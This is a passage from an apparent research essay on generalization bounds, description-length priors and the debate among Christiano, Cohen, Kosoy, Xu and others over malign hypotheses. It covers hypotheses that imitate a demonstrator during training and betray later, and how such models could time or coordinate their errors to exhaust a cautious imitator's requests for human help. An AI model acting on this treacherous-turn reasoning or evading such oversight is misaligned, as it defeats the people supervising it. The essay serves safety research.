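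*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier bounds were informative only for versions of GPT-2, an early language model, compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. The paper extends the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters by treating each token (a word or part of a word), rather than each document, as a training example, which provides many more examples. The larger models generally predicted text better but took more bits to store after compression. A short description is therefore easy to get if the model is allowed to be bad, but w is the prior weight of a model that is exactly right.

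Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They call this quantity epiplexity. In the notation of *Compositional Objectives* (2026), each program P that runs within a time limit T has a cost of

length of P + expected bits needed to encode the data using P.

The epiplexity is the length of the program that best trades off its own length against how well it fits the data. MAP prediction uses the same trade-off to choose a hypothesis.

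Finzi and colleagues can't search through all programs, so they train neural networks and estimate how many bits each has absorbed. The easier method takes the number of bits needed to encode each training token just before the network learns from it, and subtracts the number needed under the final network. A token that goes from nine bits to three contributes six. The sum over all tokens is the area between the loss curve, which tracks prediction error during training, and its final level. Random data add almost nothing because the network never learns to predict them, and very simple data add little because the network learns them almost at once.

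This estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the result needn't be an upper limit. It also doesn't show that any program of the estimated length would run within the time allowed. The stricter method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify that text to someone who already has a copy of the student. The student's description then includes everything needed to repeat its training. This method takes two to ten times as long to compute and typically gives an estimate several times smaller.

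Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method, with networks of up to 160 million parameters, to compare web text, chess games and small images. The web text had the highest epiplexity and the images the lowest. In every case, the network's description was a tiny fraction of the total information. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values.

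They also derive a formula for much larger training runs. Let D be the number of tokens and r the part of the final loss, in bits per token, that more data would remove. When computing power is no longer the constraint, the easier method gives a description length of

β/(1 − β) × r × D,

where β measures how quickly more data improve prediction. For language, they cite a typical value of about 0.28, which makes the first factor about 0.39. If r is a quarter of a bit after a trillion tokens, the description takes about 10^11 bits, or 12 gigabytes. The quarter of a bit is only an illustration, but the result is about a tenth of the size of the 70-billion-parameter file.

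At 10^11 bits, the model would be a thousandth of Christiano's figure for a person. But this estimate depends on the amount of data, and the formula implies that doubling the data makes the best description about 65 per cent longer, because more data justify recording more detail.

### Why a model of text is not a model of one person

A language model's description could be longer than a person's in some respects, because it has to cover things a particular shop clerk has never learned, such as chemistry, football results and dozens of languages. A model of the clerk alone could leave most of this out.

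It also leaves out most of what makes the clerk different from other people. A model can predict text well on average by learning what people tend to write, but the correct hypothesis has to predict what this one clerk would do in any situation. Much of that behaviour never appears in writing.

Rare situations are a particular problem because the trade-off behind epiplexity favours leaving them out. Suppose describing how the clerk would react to an armed robbery takes 500 bits but saves only 20 bits in encoding the available data. The program that minimises the combined length of the program and the encoded data omits this description. But a correct model has to include the clerk's reaction, which may be the most important thing to know about the clerk for safety.

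Measured lengths therefore don't give a reliable upper or lower limit on the length of a correct model of a person. But they suggest that 20 or 30 bits is far too few, since even very imperfect predictors of human writing seem to need vastly more unless the learner starts with a great deal of relevant knowledge.

### Learning before acting alone

Cohen and colleagues reply that the learner can watch the demonstrator make N decisions in a row before it starts acting, then use the resulting posterior weights as its new prior. The theorems apply from that point on, with the correct model's new weight in place of the original w. The learner can't do any harm while it watches, because the demonstrator makes every decision.

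Cohen and colleagues argue that this usually makes w quite large. If half the models, by weight, confidently predict one action and the other half confidently predict another, one observation nearly doubles the correct model's weight. That weight grows exponentially as long as a large fraction of the models keep predicting the wrong action.

Cohen relied on the same argument in the thread when he expected an ordinary paragraph to rule out at least half of the incorrect models that have more weight than the correct one. On this view, 2^(−10^14) is the correct model's weight before the learner has seen any data, and is a poor guide to its weight when the learner begins to act.

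Christiano also wanted the learner to take relevant facts into account first, but he still expected the probability of the truth to be quite low afterwards. The size of the original exponent supports this expectation. If each paragraph halved the rival weight, the learner would need 10^14 paragraphs. Even if each paragraph cut the rival weight by a factor of 2^500, it would need 200 billion.

There is also a limit to how much the correct model's weight can grow from watching the demonstrator alone. Under a prior based on description length, one program lists the decisions that the demonstrator makes. For T yes-or-no decisions, the list takes about T bits, so at least about 2^(−T) of the prior weight remains after the learner has seen them all. The correct model's weight can therefore grow by a factor of at most about 2^T. If a person made one such decision every second of an 80-year life,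 the exponent would fall from 10^14 by at most about 2.5 billion, or 0.0025 per cent.

Other people's writing can provide much more evidence. Each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so a trillion tokens contain at most 17 trillion. That is too little for a description of 10^14 bits, but far more than enough for one of 10^11 bits if the text is relevant. The early phase could therefore provide most of the evidence needed to identify a correct model of a person, if people are as easy to describe as the language-model estimate suggests.

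Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that watching first helps little if the rivals fail one at a time, as in Christiano's case of the lone dissenter. With a million models and one failure per step, a thousand observations raise the correct model's weight only from 1/1,000,000 to 1/999,000. If half the remaining rivals had failed at each step, the correct model would have had almost all the weight by then.

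An initial period of observation may do just as little against competent malign models. Christiano expected such a model's chance of erring at any given step to be below one divided by the number of feasible training steps, and probably far below it. If training lasts a billion steps, that chance is less than one in a billion per step. Ordinary wrong models would fail early, but most of the competent malign ones could finish training without an error.

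Christiano accepted that the error bound would be logarithmic "for a while" in practice. But he pointed out that if the designers mostly rely on this early phase, the theorem about the number of queries no longer contributes much to the safety argument. The argument then depends on the claim that enough rival models fail early, so he wanted someone to formalise that claim.

Cohen agreed, but warned that it might be very hard to do this without merely translating his informal argument into mathematics and calling it "Assumption 2". He also wasn't convinced that the logarithmic phase ever ends. Christiano thought it had to end if there were any malign models, and his position seems stronger, because a learner can't eliminate models that have made no errors yet, however quickly it eliminated the others.

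Even after watching first, the designers have to guess how large w has become when they set α. After a million observations they can look up the weight of any model, but they don't know which one is correct.

### Programs that behave alike

Christiano thought a useful theorem would need something better than the probability of the truth by itself. One improvement is to treat the truth as a set of programs rather than a single one. Many programs can make the same predictions in every situation, and their weights add up in a majority vote. The proof of the mistake bound requires only that some weight never disappears, so w can be the combined weight of all the programs that behave correctly.

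Suppose an exact description of the demonstrator's brain takes 10^14 bits, but nine-tenths of these bits never affect a decision. Then 2^(9 × 10^13) descriptions behave alike, each with a weight of 2^(−10^14). Their combined weight is 2^(−10^13), which lowers the logarithmic bound from 10^14 errors to 10^13. A shorter program that omits the irrelevant bits would also have a weight of about 2^(−10^13), so the estimate should start from the demonstrator's behaviour rather than from every detail of the brain.

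Neural networks have a similar redundancy. The 1,000 units in one layer can be rearranged, along with their connections, in about 2^8,529 ways without changing what the network computes. If the prior assigns weight to individual parameter settings and treats the units alike, the network's behaviour can have 2^8,529 times the weight of any one setting. This lowers the logarithmic bound by about 8,529 errors, but specifying the network's behaviour may still take billions of bits.

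The unanimity rule also benefits, because its limit depends on how many different ways of behaving are on the list, and duplicates don't raise that number.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator doesn't automatically combine the weights of models that behave identically if its models are individual programs. Suppose one wrong model has half the total weight, and 1,000 copies of the correct model share the other half, each with weight 0.0005. To join the top set when α is 0.01, a copy needs at least 0.01 times the combined weight of itself and the wrong model, or about 0.005. None qualifies, so the imitator consults only the wrong model, even though the correct behaviour has half the total weight.

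The designers could avoid this by merging equivalent programs before ranking them, but no general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Setting α low enough for each separate copy would also work, but it loses the advantage of pooling and makes the limit on queries much larger.

The prior weights of programs that only approximately match the demonstrator are harder to pool. A program that gets the clerk's tone slightly wrong in an email may be close enough, but one that differs only in an emergency may not be. A program counts towards a useful w only if it keeps agreeing with the demonstrator on future dangerous decisions. Past predictions don't separate malign programs from correct ones, so once the ordinary wrong models have been ruled out, the number of remaining errors or queries depends on how much weight the malign and correct programs each have.

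## Whether malign hypotheses outweigh the correct one

Data can't change the relative weight of two hypotheses that make the same predictions. If M, the malign hypothesis in the shop, had started with a hundred times the weight of the 70-day rule, it would still have had a hundred times the rule's weight when the necklace arrived.

Once the ordinary wrong hypotheses are gone, the outcome therefore depends on ε/δ, the ratio of the malign hypotheses' total prior weight to the correct one's. If the ratio is below 1, a majority vote makes no more errors. If it is 2^100, Kosoy's margin rule may need about 2^100 queries. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen used this point to answer Christiano's figure of 2^(−10^14) for a model of a person. He argued that by the time only malign rivals remain, the correct model's posterior weight should be roughly its prior weight divided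 by theirs, which might not be small.

But it might also be very small. Under a prior based on description length, a malign hypothesis's weight relative to the correct one doubles for each bit by which it is shorter. Two programs of about 10^14 bits can easily differ in length by a hundred bits or a million, and the theorems don't establish which is shorter.

### Whether betrayal takes extra bits

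Cohen's best guess was that malign models are longer than the correct one. A malign model has to predict what the demonstrator would do, because otherwise the data would refute it, and it also has to plan when and how to betray. The part that makes the predictions could be a hypothesis by itself, and it should be shorter without the planning. M fits this description because it is the 70-day rule plus an exception.

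If the exception takes 20 bits to specify, M has about a millionth of the weight of the 70-day rule. But there are about a million possible 20-bit exceptions, and together they have about as much weight as the rule they modify. Most of them would be harmless, so on Cohen's view the ratio should still be below 1.

Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole. A short program can produce a much longer one and then run it, as when a few pages of code train a large neural network. He thought a program of this kind would clearly be shorter than a direct simulation of a human, because humans are compressible. The malign version is a short program that produces an intelligent agent, which then works out the demonstrator's behaviour for its own purposes.

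Cohen's argument extends to this case. A correct model could use whatever reasoning the agent uses to compress the human, and leave out the agent. Christiano agreed that the dispute depended on this step, and said it was the part he spent most of his time on. He added that if the step always worked, designers wouldn't need further protection against malign models, because they could use the shortest model that fits the data. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he studied malign models in case it was wrong.

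Christiano also thought a small difference in length would be enough to cause trouble. If the models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the correct one needed 100 more bits than an effective malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. He would be surprised if the shortest correct and malign models were within about a billionth of each other in length, unless models keep their skills strictly separate from their values. A billionth of a trillion bits is 1,000 bits, which changes the relative weight by a factor of 2^1,000. On this view, the ratio of the two models' weights is probably either astronomically large or astronomically small, and the main uncertainty is which model has more weight.

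Hubinger gave a toy model in which skills and values are separate. Two agents use the same procedure to search for the best action and differ only in their goals, so any difference in their lengths comes from the goals. The honest agent's goal has to include everything the designers want, but the malign agent can have almost any goal, because it will behave well in training in order to pursue that goal later. If the designers' goal takes 1,000 bits to write and the malign goal takes 50, the malign agent is 950 bits shorter.

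Kosoy replied that this explains how an agent can fail when it is used in conditions that differ from its training. She didn't think it applied to her proposal, in which the training environments and the real one come from the same prior. The toy model also fits an imitator less well than an agent meant to pursue a goal. An honest imitator of the clerk needs to describe the clerk's behaviour, but it doesn't need a goal that includes everything people care about.

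Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that training a neural network to imitate people should tend to remove a malign planner. To predict well, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner can do no better than to pass on that part's answer unchanged. A constant could do the same job, so training should put the planner's parameters to better use.

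If the planner and the predictor share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to fade more gradually. They compare this to a network that has learned to recognise both the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If the network then trains only on pictures, its ability to recognise artists degrades. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

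They also doubt that the planner would form the beliefs it needs, namely that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its present answers affect what it can do after training. A planner that helps with prediction only needs to understand the current computation, so these additional beliefs make it more complex.

In the thread, Cohen raised a puzzle about the idea that malign models have an advantage in description length. Suppose a malign model ends up with more weight than the true source of the data. If the data had come from that malign model instead, a second malign model should outweigh the first, a third should outweigh the second, and so on. Christiano saw no reason for this to happen twice. He thought the first malign model gains more weight by replacing a bad prior with a better one, which lets it find the truth faster, and that a second model would have no such improvement left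 to make.

### How simple worlds could produce malign predictions

Christiano explained in 2016 how an agent inside a hypothesis might come to have a better prior than the learner. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument with examples and estimates. The argument concerns the universal (or Solomonoff) prior, which covers every program that could have printed the data and weights each by its length alone, regardless of running time.

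Xu imagines a programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks, and a command runs quoted text as an ordinary program. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is therefore to quote an ordinary program and run it with that command. If the language had safety features that ordinary programs lack, the shortest programs would avoid those too. Xu's concern is that the shortest way to predict a person may similarly be to simulate another world.

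A program could predict what someone will type next by simulating the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Running time doesn't reduce a program's prior weight, so the universe may take the fewest bits to describe, because its first moments may be simpler than a room full of objects. But the program must then pick out one person's typing from everything else that happens in the universe. The instructions that connect a simulated world to the learner's data are called bridge rules, and they may take many bits.

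The fourth possibility is to simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. In a favourable programming language, the rule takes as little as six bytes. He guesses eight bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and allows two for where to read the output. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu says he is no expert and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

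The inhabitants may have a reason to predict our world. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their universe has some weight in the universal priors of other civilisations. They can then try to control what the program simulating them prints. Xu gives an example from our side, a program that simulates our universe and prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control its output by moving iron to or from the Moon.

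Replying to Cohen, Christiano imagined our descendants discovering that a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with 22 states can describe all of physics, and that perhaps one civilisation in a million uses such machines to define a universal prior. They study which civilisations base decisions on that prior, and what data those civilisations feed into it. They then write matching data wherever a simple program might read it, by running high-energy experiments, building enormous structures or setting up vast numbers of cameras. After a long series of correct predictions, they could write a false one that leads to a decision they want.

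Malign hypotheses gain weight because the civilisations behind them can concentrate on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours any particular civilisation, and that about one decision in a thousand is important. A civilisation that considers only the important decisions in those universes can give them between 10^9 and 10^12 times as much weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

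A direct simulation of our universe doesn't have this advantage. It has to specify the location of the data among everything in the universe, without using the fact that someone is about to base an important decision on them.

Xu also answers the objection that betrayal makes a program longer. In this case, the program contains only the physics of a simple world and a place to read the output. The world's inhabitants work out the plan to betray because it serves their interests. Unlike M's exception, which takes extra bits to specify, their plan therefore adds nothing to the program's length.

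His other comparison is less convincing, because it shows that a malign hypothesis has enough bytes to describe a civilisation, but not that it is shorter than the correct hypothesis. He estimates that data about an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that fits them must be at least about a million bytes long. Describing a world with intelligent life takes at most a thousand of those bytes, which leaves plenty to make its inhabitants interested in this decision. But the correct hypothesis can use the same million bytes.

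### An explanation without the aliens

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor can concentrate on important cases without simulating anyone. They compare three explanations of a set of human actions.

| Explanation | What the program has to specify |
|---|---|
| Direct | How Earth works, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Important worlds | What makes a world important and exploitable, which such world is Earth, and where on Earth the data come from |
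| Aliens | A world whose inhabitants sample important and exploitable worlds, which such world is Earth, and where on Earth the data come from |

Another program can sample directly from whatever distribution the aliens sample from. Cohen and Hutter claim that this program, the second in the table, is much simpler than the third.

Cohen and Hutter also think part of Christiano's original argument is mistaken. He began by noting that a direct explanation must specify where in the world the data come from, which takes enough bits that another explanation could be shorter. But the aliens also have to pick the right location, so the third explanation needs bits for this too. Cohen and Hutter say that Christiano once seemed to accept this, but that they have struggled to get clarity on it in later conversations.

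The second and third explanations differ only in how they define the distribution over important worlds. Suppose writing the definition directly takes a bits, and specifying a world whose inhabitants arrive at the same definition takes b bits. The second explanation never betrays, so its weight counts towards the correct side. Comparing only these two explanations, the ratio of malign to correct weight is then about

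2^(a − b).

If the correct hypothesis takes a = 200 bits to specify and the aliens' hypothesis takes b = 300, the aliens' hypothesis has negligible weight by comparison. If a is 300 and b is 200, the aliens' hypothesis outweighs the correct one by a factor of 2^100, which is the size of ratio Christiano fears. In both cases the difference in length is 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text.

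A defender of the malign-prior argument asked in another discussion how many bits a program would need to specify that people's predictions of some data, made with the universal prior, are very important. He thought it unlikely to need fewer bits than a program specifying some feature of a rich universe that living beings can control. Nobody has written either program, so this is a guess about how their lengths compare.

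Cohen and Hutter give reasons to think b is large. Intelligent beings wouldn't necessarily do any of this, because the scheme would take a lot of resources, its benefit is extremely abstract, and those who attempt it can never check whether it worked. The program may therefore need extra bits to specify a civilisation that would try anyway.

Christiano had argued that a civilisation's reluctance to try the scheme adds only a few bits to the hypothesis. If the civilisation tries it with a probability of only 1 per cent, and chooses at random, specifying the case in which it does takes about seven bits. Cohen objected that the story relies on random choices at every step, each replacing sensible behaviour, so that together they leave little or nothing for the civilisation's intelligence to explain. In his view, a program with the preference for important decisions written directly into it would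 then be shorter.

He added that the civilisation can't find out which parts of its world the program prints. He took a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 combinations, or about 10^38, and even a billion years of study wouldn't help the inhabitants guess which is the real one, because they have no evidence about it.

Christiano answered that none of those 3^80 combinations prints the record of a camera on Earth either. A program that reads data from a hard drive moving through space needs a lot of extra machinery. A civilisation that understands its physics can put data where much simpler machinery would find it, and can use many such places at once. He conceded that a camera on Earth has the advantage of existing earlier in history, when less is going on, but he thought this made little difference.

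That seems a good answer to the claim that aliens can't control a useful output, but it doesn't affect the second explanation in the table, which doesn't need aliens to control anything.

Cohen and Hutter's last objection is that if the aliens were the simplest explanation of the data, we should also conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding us our own experiences. Kosoy made a similar argument in the 2021 thread and then withdrew it. She had argued that the laws of our universe either have a much shorter description inside a malign simulation or don't. If they don't, ε/δ shouldn't be large. If they do, we are almost certainly in such a simulation and have bigger problems than AI, because the simulators will probably switch the simulation off once they have carried out their attack.

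Christiano replied that a prior people write down may differ greatly from what they believe. The shortest good predictor might reason about which parts of reality matter and attend only to those, but Christiano wouldn't conclude that reality works that way. Kosoy at first answered that anyone who rejects an algorithm's predictions is either wrong or should use a different algorithm. She also thought a simulation would be the shorter explanation only if there were an unlikely coincidence among the physical constants.

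She later marked the argument as wrong. A malign simulation can explain why the AI finds itself at a point that suits an attack, which makes the bridge rules much shorter, so it doesn't have to explain the laws of physics any better. This also weakens Cohen and Hutter's objection, since a learner may give the aliens a lot of weight because of a defect in its prior that people don't share.

### Changing the prior

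Kosoy proposed removing the malign hypotheses' advantage by making long bridge rules cheap. Her prior draws a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program h from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number n from a simple distribution with a very high average.
3. Build a finite automaton with n states, choosing its transitions at random. (A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states.)
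4. Run the output of h through the automaton.

Kosoy thinks of the program as specifying the physics, which should be short but may take a long time to run. The automaton specifies the bridge rule, which should be quick to run but may be long. Every hypothesis gets a large allowance for the length of its bridge rule, so a malign simulation should no longer gain by having a shorter one. She hoped to prove a theorem along these lines, that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar beliefs.

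Christiano had considered a very similar idea and found that giant universes caused a problem. The program could run every possible computation, and the automaton could then use its free allowance to select whichever one a malign hypothesis needed.

Kosoy replied with a calculation. To pick out one program of length n, the random automaton has to contain a particular smaller automaton with about n states. If the whole automaton has m states, there are at most m^n ways to assign its states to the roles in the smaller one. Each assignment works only if about 2n transitions all lead to the right state, which has probability m^(−2n). The chance of success is therefore about

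m^n × m^(−2n) = m^(−n).

Writing the program out directly would reduce the probability by a factor of only 2^n. With n = 100 and m = 1,000, the chance is about 10^(−300) for the automaton and about 10^(−30) for writing the program out. Moving the choice into the bridge rule therefore makes a hypothesis much less likely.

This answers the objection about giant universes, but the same calculation raises a doubt about the proposal. The correct hypothesis also needs a bridge rule to find the clerk in the universe. If only one automaton will do, the correct hypothesis's prior weight seems to be multiplied by m^(−n) as well, and a malign hypothesis with a simpler bridge rule gets a smaller penalty. The proposal would work only if many automata served the correct hypothesis equally well, and the theorem Kosoy hopes for would have to prove this.

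Christiano also saw other flaws in the universal prior, such as its choice of programming language and its failure to account for which observers are likely to be using it. He found it frightening to rely on getting the prior right, since an attacker might exploit any remaining gap. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless. If a prior favours some kind of universe, the attackers it favours will have evolved in such universes and will tend to share its bias. They will then target universes like their own, which makes them worse at predicting ours. Most biases would therefore change ε and δ in similar ways.

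Christiano preferred to make the learner as good at reasoning as any agent inside its hypotheses. If such an agent notices that some decisions matter more than others and simulates only those, the learner should notice this too and adjust its own beliefs. He thought that if the learner couldn't do this, people would have other problems with AI anyway. Kosoy said she didn't understand the proposal and asked for a link.

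Another possible remedy is to penalise running time. Xu points out that a simulated civilisation has to evolve, learn its own physics and simulate other universes before it can predict anything. A prior that favours fast programs might therefore give it little weight. The version of the cautious imitator that a computer could run considers only fast programs, so it may already exclude most civilisations that would have to evolve from scratch.

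Favoring fast programs may not exclude every malign one, though. Xu reports an argument by Hubinger that a fast program can contain another program that is slower than necessary. For example, one quick way to classify pictures is to search for a neural network that can do it. Finding an efficient network may take longer than finding an inefficient one, and the inefficient network's extra computation could serve another purpose.

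A reviewer of Xu's essay argued that the problem extends far beyond the universal prior. In the reviewer's parable, wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being wonders why it sees the world from its own position rather than a milkmaid's or a lump of water's. It concludes that another civilisation is probably simulating its particular point of view, and it decides to serve the simulators instead of the wizards. On this account, any powerful learner is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, judges hypotheses only by its own observations, and can work out what other civilisations are likely to exist.

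The reviewer also doubted that asking for help would be enough. A commenter had suggested that an AI stop whenever its motives conflict. The reviewer replied that an AI that stops for every small conflict will never do anything, but one that allows some margin will follow the malign hypotheses, because they are astronomically more likely from its point of view. If ε/δ is enormous, an AI using Kosoy's margin rule has the first of these problems, because it asks for help almost constantly.

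Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives the argument some credence after earlier doubts. He notes that the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer, although anything that makes inferences about our universe must be part of it. This looks like a mistake an attacker could exploit, but he still has many reservations. One reader replied that no machine can run the universal prior exactly, and the argument may or may not apply to approximations.

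Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano himself considers the argument possibly, but not likely, correct for the advanced AI systems that people will actually build.

### When malign hypotheses would err

Even if the malign hypotheses together are much heavier than the correct one, they can exhaust the human only by erring at different steps.

In the 2021 thread, Cohen expected many malign models to choose the same few valuable moments for their errors rather than spread them out over time. He called spreading them out a public good for malign models, because a model that errs early helps the others and gains nothing itself.

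Christiano didn't think competent models would crowd together like this. If the learner is almost certain to ask for help at the best moment but much less likely to at another, a competent model will choose the other moment. Cohen compared the crowding to competition between firms, which can drive prices down until nobody makes a profit, even though they would all prefer higher prices. Christiano replied that those firms have nowhere else to sell. If there were more countries than firms, each firm could move to a country with less competition, and the most attractive markets would lose their advantage as they filled up.

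Cohen accepted that models might be more likely to be discovered if they erred at the same time, though he didn't think this was obvious. He argued that models would weigh this risk against the value of erring at that moment, but wouldn't treat the benefit to the human as another reason to spread out. Some would therefore still err together.

Christiano's lower limit on the loss doesn't depend on how the models spread out. With a billion queries and a billion competent malign models, the loss is at least the harm from the billionth-best opportunity. For a learner that decides at random when to ask, he considered two billion models. With a billion queries, the learner's average chance of asking across the two billion best opportunities is at most one half, so at some of them the chance is one half or less. A competent model can attack at one of those, which makes the expected loss at least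 half the harm from the two-billionth-best opportunity.

How bad this is depends on how quickly the harm falls off from the worst opportunity to the next ones. If the most harmful opportunity would cause $1 trillion in damage and the nth most harmful would cause $1 trillion divided by n, the two-billionth would cause $500. But if a system makes billions of decisions that could each cause a catastrophe, the two-billionth may be as bad as the first.

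Christiano said the argument wasn't fully formal, partly because it assumes that no single model has much influence on when the learner asks the human. That assumption fails if the learner asks whenever the models it consults disagree. As long as it still consults the correct model, any deterministic model that errs will trigger a query. Christiano's limit then applies only if the human stops answering, and the models would have to bring this about by taking turns to betray, each for the others' benefit.

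### Whether malign hypotheses would cooperate

Hubinger asked why capable malign models couldn't solve this coordination problem. Cohen answered that they face it only once and can't communicate. If two models cooperate, a third that doesn't cooperate benefits just as much, and such models will always exist because anyone can write one down. A cooperative model would have to help them all indiscriminately, which Cohen thought no decision theory would recommend.

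Hubinger replied that anyone can also write down models that cooperate, whether or not cooperating is rational for them. Cohen answered that a model that doesn't arise naturally from a simple program needs extra bits to specify its willingness to cooperate, which reduce its weight. He added that the cooperative models would gain no advantage over the others. He compared the models to people who share public fruit trees, where those who wait for the fruit to ripen lose it to those who eat it slightly early.

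Another commenter pointed out that the agents simulated by different malign models might cooperate because their interests overlap. They might prefer that agents from another malign model take control, rather than have a 0.1 per cent chance of taking control themselves and a 99.9 per cent chance that the humans end the experiment. Cohen agreed that this might be true of some models, but expected them to have little total weight, because agents in one simulated world would probably see almost nothing of value in a world run by agents from another.

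Xu is more willing to expect cooperation between simulated civilisations. He is responding to the objection that civilisations with different aims would cancel each other out and so wouldn't bother. If a hundred of them have equal influence over a decision, each can act with a probability of 1 per cent and expect to get a hundredth of the resources, which may be worth the effort if the resources are vast. He thinks they would keep to this arrangement because each knows that the others reason the same way. They might also agree on a shared aim by predicting what the others would accept.

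Beings who can simulate other civilisations in detail may be able to tell which ones would cooperate and help only those. Cohen's argument about indiscriminate cooperation is therefore weaker against them than against simpler malign models. But a civilisation with that much foresight needs a lot of computing time, which a learner limited to fast programs doesn't allow.

The malign models could also cooperate by all waiting, as in Hubinger's example of models that copy the correct one until the imitator stops consulting it. Waiting gains them nothing if the threshold α is low enough to keep the correct model in the top set. Cohen said the remaining question is then how long queries take to become infrequent, since every malign model with enough weight can still force a query by betraying.

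## What happens when the correct model is missing or only one model is kept

If the correct hypothesis isn't on the learner's list, its prior weight w is zero. Every mistake bound that depends on 1/w or log(1/w) is then infinite, so it doesn't limit the number of mistakes.

Suppose the clerk accepts items up to 65 days old, but the program has only its original eight hypotheses (the seven limits from 10 to 70 days, and M) and uses the unanimity rule. A customer brings an item bought 62 days ago. The 70-day rule and M predict "accept" and the other six predict "refuse", so the program asks. The clerk accepts, which eliminates those six. The next item is 68 days old. Both remaining hypotheses predict "accept", so the program accepts it without asking, although the clerk would have refused. Because it didn't ask, it learns nothing, and it will make the same mistake on every later item between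 66 and 70 days old.

A majority-vote learner would at least receive the clerk's answer to the 68-day-old item. But that answer contradicts both remaining hypotheses, so the learner has none left to use for predictions.

Hypotheses that give probabilities don't run out in this way, but the learner may never settle on a good prediction. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's research, gives an example with coin flips. The learner assumes the coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from the flips so far. If heads and tails simply alternate, the estimate settles at one half, which is reasonable even though it misses the pattern. The estimate never settles if the sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has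 just come up, which won't appear in the next run. It needs about a third of that next run to bring its estimate back past one half. A learner that bets on the likelier side is therefore wrong on about a third of all flips, however long the sequence continues.

### Whether the list can contain a person

Realizability requires one hypothesis on the list to give exactly the right probabilities in every situation. An agent that tries to model the whole world can't easily satisfy this, because the world includes the agent, and a program can't contain a perfect model of something more complex than itself. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that an imitator, which only has to model a person, avoids the difficulty because it "can just be bigger than the demonstrator".

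He thought that even modelling the whole world would cause little trouble in theory. As long as nothing breaks into the computer, a model of everything outside it that is conditioned on this predicts the data as well as a model that includes the computer.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* rejects the claim about size. It deliberately underestimates the brain's complexity by assuming 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different configurations each. Even then, there are 10^100 different brains, and a learner that runs a model of each would need 10^100 times the processing power of a human brain.

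This seems right about any learner people could build, though it doesn't refute Cohen's theorem, which puts no limit on computing power. Although a computer somewhat bigger than a brain could run the correct model, the learner doesn't know which model is correct, so it has to consider the others too.

One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that a learner must be able to simulate the truth to learn it. For example, the truth might be one of two rules that assign a number to any network of points and lines. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both numbers are extremely hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose its question can tell the rules apart by asking about a single network of n points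 that are all connected, because the first rule gives n and the second gives 1.

Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and includes an exact description of the real universe. The example is also of little help to an imitator, because it would know which rule was correct but still be unable to compute that rule's predictions.

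Some plans for building capable AI also make the demonstrator more complex over time. A model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of the previous model, and the designers then repeat the process with the new model. Kosoy pointed out that after enough rounds, the person and the copies together are too complex to simulate exactly, even if the person alone was not.

### When the best model is only approximately right

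Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They leave aside the case in which the list contains only an approximation close to the demonstrator, but they find it plausible that if the best approximation rarely produces a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely produce it either.

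A small calculation shows why this is hard to prove. Suppose the clerk accepts 90 per cent of one kind of request. The program starts with two equally weighted models. The harmless one gives "accept" a probability of 85 per cent, and the malign one gives it exactly 90 per cent until it betrays. This small disagreement makes the cautious imitator query the clerk on 5 per cent of requests. The clerk's answers typically raise the malign model's relative weight by about 1.1 per cent per query. After a thousand queries, or about 20,000 requests, the malign model has about 54,000 times the weight of the harmless one. If the threshold α is 10^(−4), the harmless model is no longer in the top set, and only the malign model determines the imitator's output.

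Choosing a smaller α only delays this, by about 211 queries for each further factor of ten. If the harmless model had been exactly right, the malign one could not have gained on it by predicting well, and Theorem 2 would have protected the harmless model forever.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* makes the same objection in general terms. Consulting several hypotheses is safe only if malign ones never predict better than the harmless one, and in a complicated world no realistic hypothesis predicts everything correctly.

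Designers could drop realizability and ask only that the learner do nearly as well as the best policy in some class, as in the weighted majority algorithm. But that algorithm sees the correct answer at every step. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why such guarantees are much harder to get in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only its result. They say that regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, which is a factor of 2^500 for 2^1000 policies.

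### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

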